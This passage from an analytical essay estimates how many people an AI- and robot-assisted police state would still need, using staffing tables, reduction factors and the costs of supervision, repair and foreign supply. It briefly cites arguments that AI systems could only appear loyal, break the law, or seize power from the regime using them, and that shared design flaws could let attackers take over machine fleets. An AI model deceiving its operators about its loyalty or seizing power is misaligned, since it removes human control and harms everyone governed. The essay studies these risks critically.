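He is also more cautious about robot soldiers than the report might suggest. In the AXRP interview he calls the one-for-one replacement of soldiers by robots "just a simplification", and expects hundreds of different AI systems to control hundreds of kinds of equipment. His point is that this would make secret control by one company harder. It would probably also require more support staff, since each kind of machine needs its own spare parts and people who know how to fix it.

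Other writers are vaguer about numbers:

- Kulveit and colleagues write that AI could "massively automate" the security forces, and might let a state predict unrest and shut it down before it becomes a threat. They do not say how many people would remain. Their argument doesn't need the number to approach zero, because even a force a third of its present size would give people fewer chances to refuse.
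- MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that a dictator could build an army and police force of totally loyal drones and robots to suppress uprisings. They expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into a decade. They also calculate that one deadly, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit in a large aircraft hangar, but this measures the ability to kill people, not to govern them.
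- *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes two limits on traditional weapons, that a person can control only one drone and that a person may refuse an unethical order. The first limit is already out of date, as Ukrainian pilots with five bombers show.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) disputes that the machines would be loyal, but not that they would save labour. It argues that "machine loyalty" would not be loyalty in the human sense, because nobody can motivate or punish an autonomous AI system as they can an official, and that such systems could break the law or undermine the regime that uses them. Forethought partly agrees, and thinks a coup using AI that only appeared loyal might succeed for a while, until the AI took power for itself. A ruler who feared this would have to pay people to watch the machines.

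### Divide first, then add

To combine the tasks, we divide the staff of each one by its own reduction factor and add the results:

remaining staff = (staff of first task ÷ its factor) + (staff of second task ÷ its factor) + …

As machines replace more people, the tasks they do worst soon account for most of the remaining staff. Suppose a force of 60,000 includes 8,000 people who make arrests and investigate, and machines cannot replace any of them. Even if every other task needed nobody, those 8,000 would remain, so machines could shrink the whole force by a factor of at most 7.5. Computer engineers call the same rule Amdahl's law. Speeding up one part of a program helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the running time.

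Averaging the factors also gives the wrong answer. In the large-savings case below, the six factors average 3.9, which would leave about 15,000 people, but the correct total is 20,800.

A machine may also save labour in two tasks, but the estimate should count each person replaced only once. If a checkpoint camera replaces a guard who reads number plates, the estimate should not count that guard again among the watchers saved.

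### A force of 60,000

The example is a country of ten million with a security force of 60,000, or 6 per 1,000 inhabitants, the same density as East Germany's on the narrow count. This is a low starting point for a repressive state, because secret police, assistants and hired guards would raise the total to between 75,000 and 120,000. The example also assumes no insurgency.

The division into six tasks is an assumption, since governments don't publish one. So are all the factors, which stand in brackets.

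| Task | Staff now | Modest savings | Large savings | A fiftieth of the staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching | 10,000 | 5,000 (2) | 1,000 (10) | 200 |
| Patrol and armed response | 15,000 | 12,000 (1.25) | 3,000 (5) | 300 |
| Guarding, checkpoints and searches | 12,000 | 9,600 (1.25) | 4,000 (3) | 240 |
| Arrest and investigation | 8,000 | 8,000 (1) | 5,300 (1.5) | 160 |
| Detention | 5,000 | 4,500 (1.1) | 2,500 (2) | 100 |
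| Supply, repair and administration | 10,000 | 11,000 (0.9) | 5,000 (2) | 200 |
| Total | 60,000 | 50,100 (1.2) | 20,800 (2.9) | 1,200 (50) |

The case with modest savings stays close to what machines have done so far. The case with large savings assumes much better machines, but people still do most of the work of handling other people. The last column assumes that robots cut the staff needed for every task to a fiftieth.

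The evidence for the first two sets of factors varies a good deal:

- For watching, nobody has measured a factor directly. A factor of two is plausible where a city used to employ some people to watch screens, and ten is a generous upper figure for collecting, identifying and choosing.
- For patrol, 1.25 is what American police drones achieve on the calls they fly to, if they close a fifth of them and the pilots don't count. Extending it to all patrol work is already generous. No evidence supports a factor of five.
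- For guarding, the checkpoint example gave factors between 1.2 and 1.8. Only airport gates, an unusually easy case, might reach three.
- For arrest and investigation, no machine reduces the number of officers who make an arrest. The factor of 1.5 would be right if half of the 8,000 people were investigators and software cut their number to a third.
- For detention, the ten automated prisons gave 1.3, which was itself a guess. A government could approach two by sending half its prisoners home with electronic tags, though many determined opponents would have to go back to a cell.
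- For support, the modest case adds 1,000 people, because large drones need more maintainers than pilots. The large case assumes the opposite.

The support figure in the large case is doubtful. The force now has one support worker for every five other people. At the same ratio, with modest savings, the 39,100 people remaining outside support would need about 7,800 support workers, leaving about 3,200 for the new machines. With large savings, the 15,800 people remaining outside support would need about 3,200, leaving about 1,800 for the machines, although the force would own many more of them.

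If each small drone flies for 30 minutes and then needs ten minutes of one person's work, these 1,800 people, at five per post, could keep about 1,100 drones in the air, one for every 9,000 inhabitants. That would leave nobody to repair the drones or look after the cameras, scanners and ground robots.

### Which assumptions matter most

The next table starts from the 20,800 people in the case with large savings and changes one factor at a time.

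| Change | Total staff |
|---|---|
| Watching needs nobody at all | 19,800 |
| Detention factor falls from 2 to 1.3 | 22,200 |
| Guarding factor falls from 3 to 1.8 | 23,500 |
| Arrest and investigation factor falls from 1.5 to 1 | 23,500 |
| Support factor falls from 2 to 1 | 25,800 |
| Patrol factor falls from 5 to 1.25 | 29,800 |
| The last five changes together | 41,500 |

Perfecting surveillance would save only another 1,000 people, although it gets most of the attention in arguments about automated repression. Patrol matters far more, because it is the largest task and its factor of five has the least support. The bottom row keeps the generous factor of ten for surveillance but uses more cautious figures for the other tasks, which cuts the force by a factor of about 1.4.

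The size of the starting force matters at least as much as any factor. The large savings reduce a force of 120,000 people to about 42,000. They reduce a force of 200,000, the number that 20 per 1,000 inhabitants implies for a country in revolt, to about 69,000, which is more than the quiet country employed before it bought any machines.

### What 1,200 people would have to do

If each post takes five people to staff, only 240 of the 1,200 would be on duty at any moment. The original 60,000 people filled about 12,000 posts, so the force would need at least 12,000 robots, one for each post.

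On patrol, 60 people on duty would supervise 3,000 robots, or 50 each. If a robot needs two minutes of attention each time it gets help, helping all 50 once takes 100 minutes. An operator kept busy no more than 70 percent of the time could then help each robot only about once every two hours and twenty minutes. In between, the robot would have to handle drunks, fights and people who refuse to show their papers without help.

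Time for repairs would be just as short. The 200 support workers have about 350,000 working hours a year between them, or 29 hours per robot, even if none of them does any office work. The armed robot that held a position in Ukraine needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours. If each police robot needed servicing that often, 29 hours a year would allow less than ten minutes each time. A police robot would rarely need reloading, but the machines would probably still have to do most of each other's repairs.

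A ruler who shared the doubts in *Algorithmic A-Legality* might want more people. If each person on duty supervised 20 robots, there would be 600 posts and it would take 3,000 people to fill them, which would more than double the force.

No evidence favors a fiftieth over other fractions. A hundredth would give 600 people and a thousandth would give 60. Once robots can do all the tasks, including searches and arrests, the size of the staff depends almost entirely on how many human supervisors the ruler wants to keep. Forethought's scenario is an example of this case, and the arithmetic doesn't rule it out. But reaching 1,200 people would require machines to start handling people who resist, not just a few more years of gradual savings like those in the second column.

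The totals also don't show how often people or machines would refuse orders. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that careful designers might make military AI more reliably opposed to coups than human soldiers are. In that case, a smaller staff would not necessarily mean fewer refusals, but a ruler who chose the machines himself would be unlikely to ask for this feature.

### Dropping some of the work

These totals may be too high for a ruler who doesn't care what happens to the population. He could punish suspects without investigating them, and kill or expel opponents instead of imprisoning them. Removing the staff for arrest, investigation and detention lowers the total in the case with large savings from 20,800 people to 13,000. If he also gave up poor regions and held only the capital, a port and an oilfield, he would need even fewer.

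The objection is fair, because the estimate measures control and some rulers may accept less. But dropping one task often adds work to another. In the surveillance example, arresting everyone the software flagged took three times as much labour as investigating them, and the prisoners then needed guards.

The low starting figure of 60,000 depends on most people obeying without being forced. Kulveit and colleagues note that even democratic states keep order and collect taxes mainly because people comply voluntarily. If indiscriminate killing turned a quiet country into one in revolt, the starting figure could rise to 200,000, and the increase would cancel out the entire reduction in staff from using machines.

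Davidson says in the AXRP interview that a president with a robot army would probably use it to send protesters home rather than shoot them all, because it helps if people still see his leadership as legitimate. He also mentions a military regime in Ghana that handed power back because so many parts of society were dissatisfied.

The reply is weaker if AI can also run the economy, because the ruler then loses less by driving people away. But he would still have to deal with those who fight back.

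### Staff for emergencies

The estimate covers routine work, so a force of that size may lose control during unrest. When riots broke out in Ürümqi in 2009, Beijing had to send in nearly 30,000 extra people. If unrest tripled the work of patrol, arrest and detention, the country would need about 42,000 people instead of 20,800, even with large savings.

For a few weeks, 20,800 people working twelve-hour days can do the work that normally takes 52,000, because each post then needs two people instead of five. This works only if mechanics and camera analysts can fill in on patrol. Long shifts help least with detention, because people arrested in one week may stay in prison for years.

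Robots that already work around the clock have no such reserve, because they have no days off to cancel, so the ruler has to own spares. Storing spare robots may well be cheaper than paying soldiers to wait in barracks, since robots draw no wages. But somebody has to maintain them, and a remotely controlled spare is useless without an extra operator.

Automation therefore removes some of the spare capacity that a human force has without planning for it. The original 60,000 people could have done the work of 150,000 by working longer hours.

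Better surveillance might make emergencies rarer, as Kulveit and colleagues expect and the Chinese data on protests suggest. That would greatly reduce overtime but do less to shrink the reserve, because its size depends on the worst riot a government expects rather than how many riots it has.

### The people who make the machines

The count includes the people who repair the machines but leaves out those who design and build them, write their software and make their chips. Adding all of them would be unfair, since an ordinary police force also depends on people who make vehicles, rifles and uniforms, and nobody counts them as police. Only the extra labour that the machines require should be added.

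Suppose the force owns 20,000 machines, and each lasts three years and takes 200 hours of labour to build (all invented figures). Replacing them takes about 1.3 million hours a year, the work of roughly 760 people, which barely changes a total of 20,800 people. But if each machine lasts only a month, perhaps because opponents attack it with drones, replacing them takes more than 27,000 people. The objection is therefore minor in a quiet country but could be decisive in a war.

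Prices are another rough measure of this hidden labour. Forethought cites a 2025 estimate by Benjamin Todd that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, including a share of its purchase price. At that rate, filling one post around the clock for a year would cost about $158,000. Five guards would cost $30,000, using the invented figure from earlier of $6,000 a year for a member of the security force. Even if the robot could do the job, it would cost about five times as much, partly because skilled people have to build and maintain it.

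Todd thinks the cost could fall below $1 an hour once factories make such robots in large numbers. The post would then cost less than $9,000 a year. The robot is cheaper than these guards at any cost below about $3.40 an hour.

Forethought goes further, arguing that once AI can do both mental and physical work, machines could design and make weapons without any human involvement. This would remove the makers and repairers from the count. But this argument applies only to the last column of the table. A robot that can take apart and mend any other robot could probably also search a car, so it makes little sense to assume factories without workers alongside checkpoints that still need human searchers.

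### Suppliers abroad

A ruler could also leave much of the work to foreigners. He could buy machines abroad, have foreign contractors maintain them, and let operators and analysts work from another country, as American drone pilots do. If all the watchers and support staff in the case with large savings worked for foreign companies, only 14,800 people would remain on his payroll.

Foreign troops could replace many of these 14,800 too, but they have to rotate. If a third of them are in the country at any time, keeping 14,800 there takes about 44,000 in all.

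Foreign staff reduce the number of citizens whose cooperation a ruler needs, and he may prefer them because they are less likely to have relatives among the protesters. But the work still takes the same number of people, and the power to refuse passes to their employers and governments. A foreign government can stop exports with one decision, whereas 5,000 mechanics have to organise to go on strike. China's restrictions on drone sales hurt the rebels in Myanmar, and Russian units in Ukraine lost their Starlink connections when one company switched them off.

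Buying machines from several countries protects a ruler against any one of them. It also reduces a risk Forethought describes, that machines designed by the same AI systems share weaknesses an attacker could use to disable or seize many of them at once. But a mixed fleet needs technicians and spare parts for every make, which raises the number of support staff again.

Suppliers of advanced AI could try to prevent its misuse by refusing to sell it to countries at high risk of a coup, or by selling versions that will not help with one. Davidson discusses both options in the AXRP interview, but he worries that they would only delay misuse, because China could eventually develop powerful AI and sell access to any autocracy that wants it.
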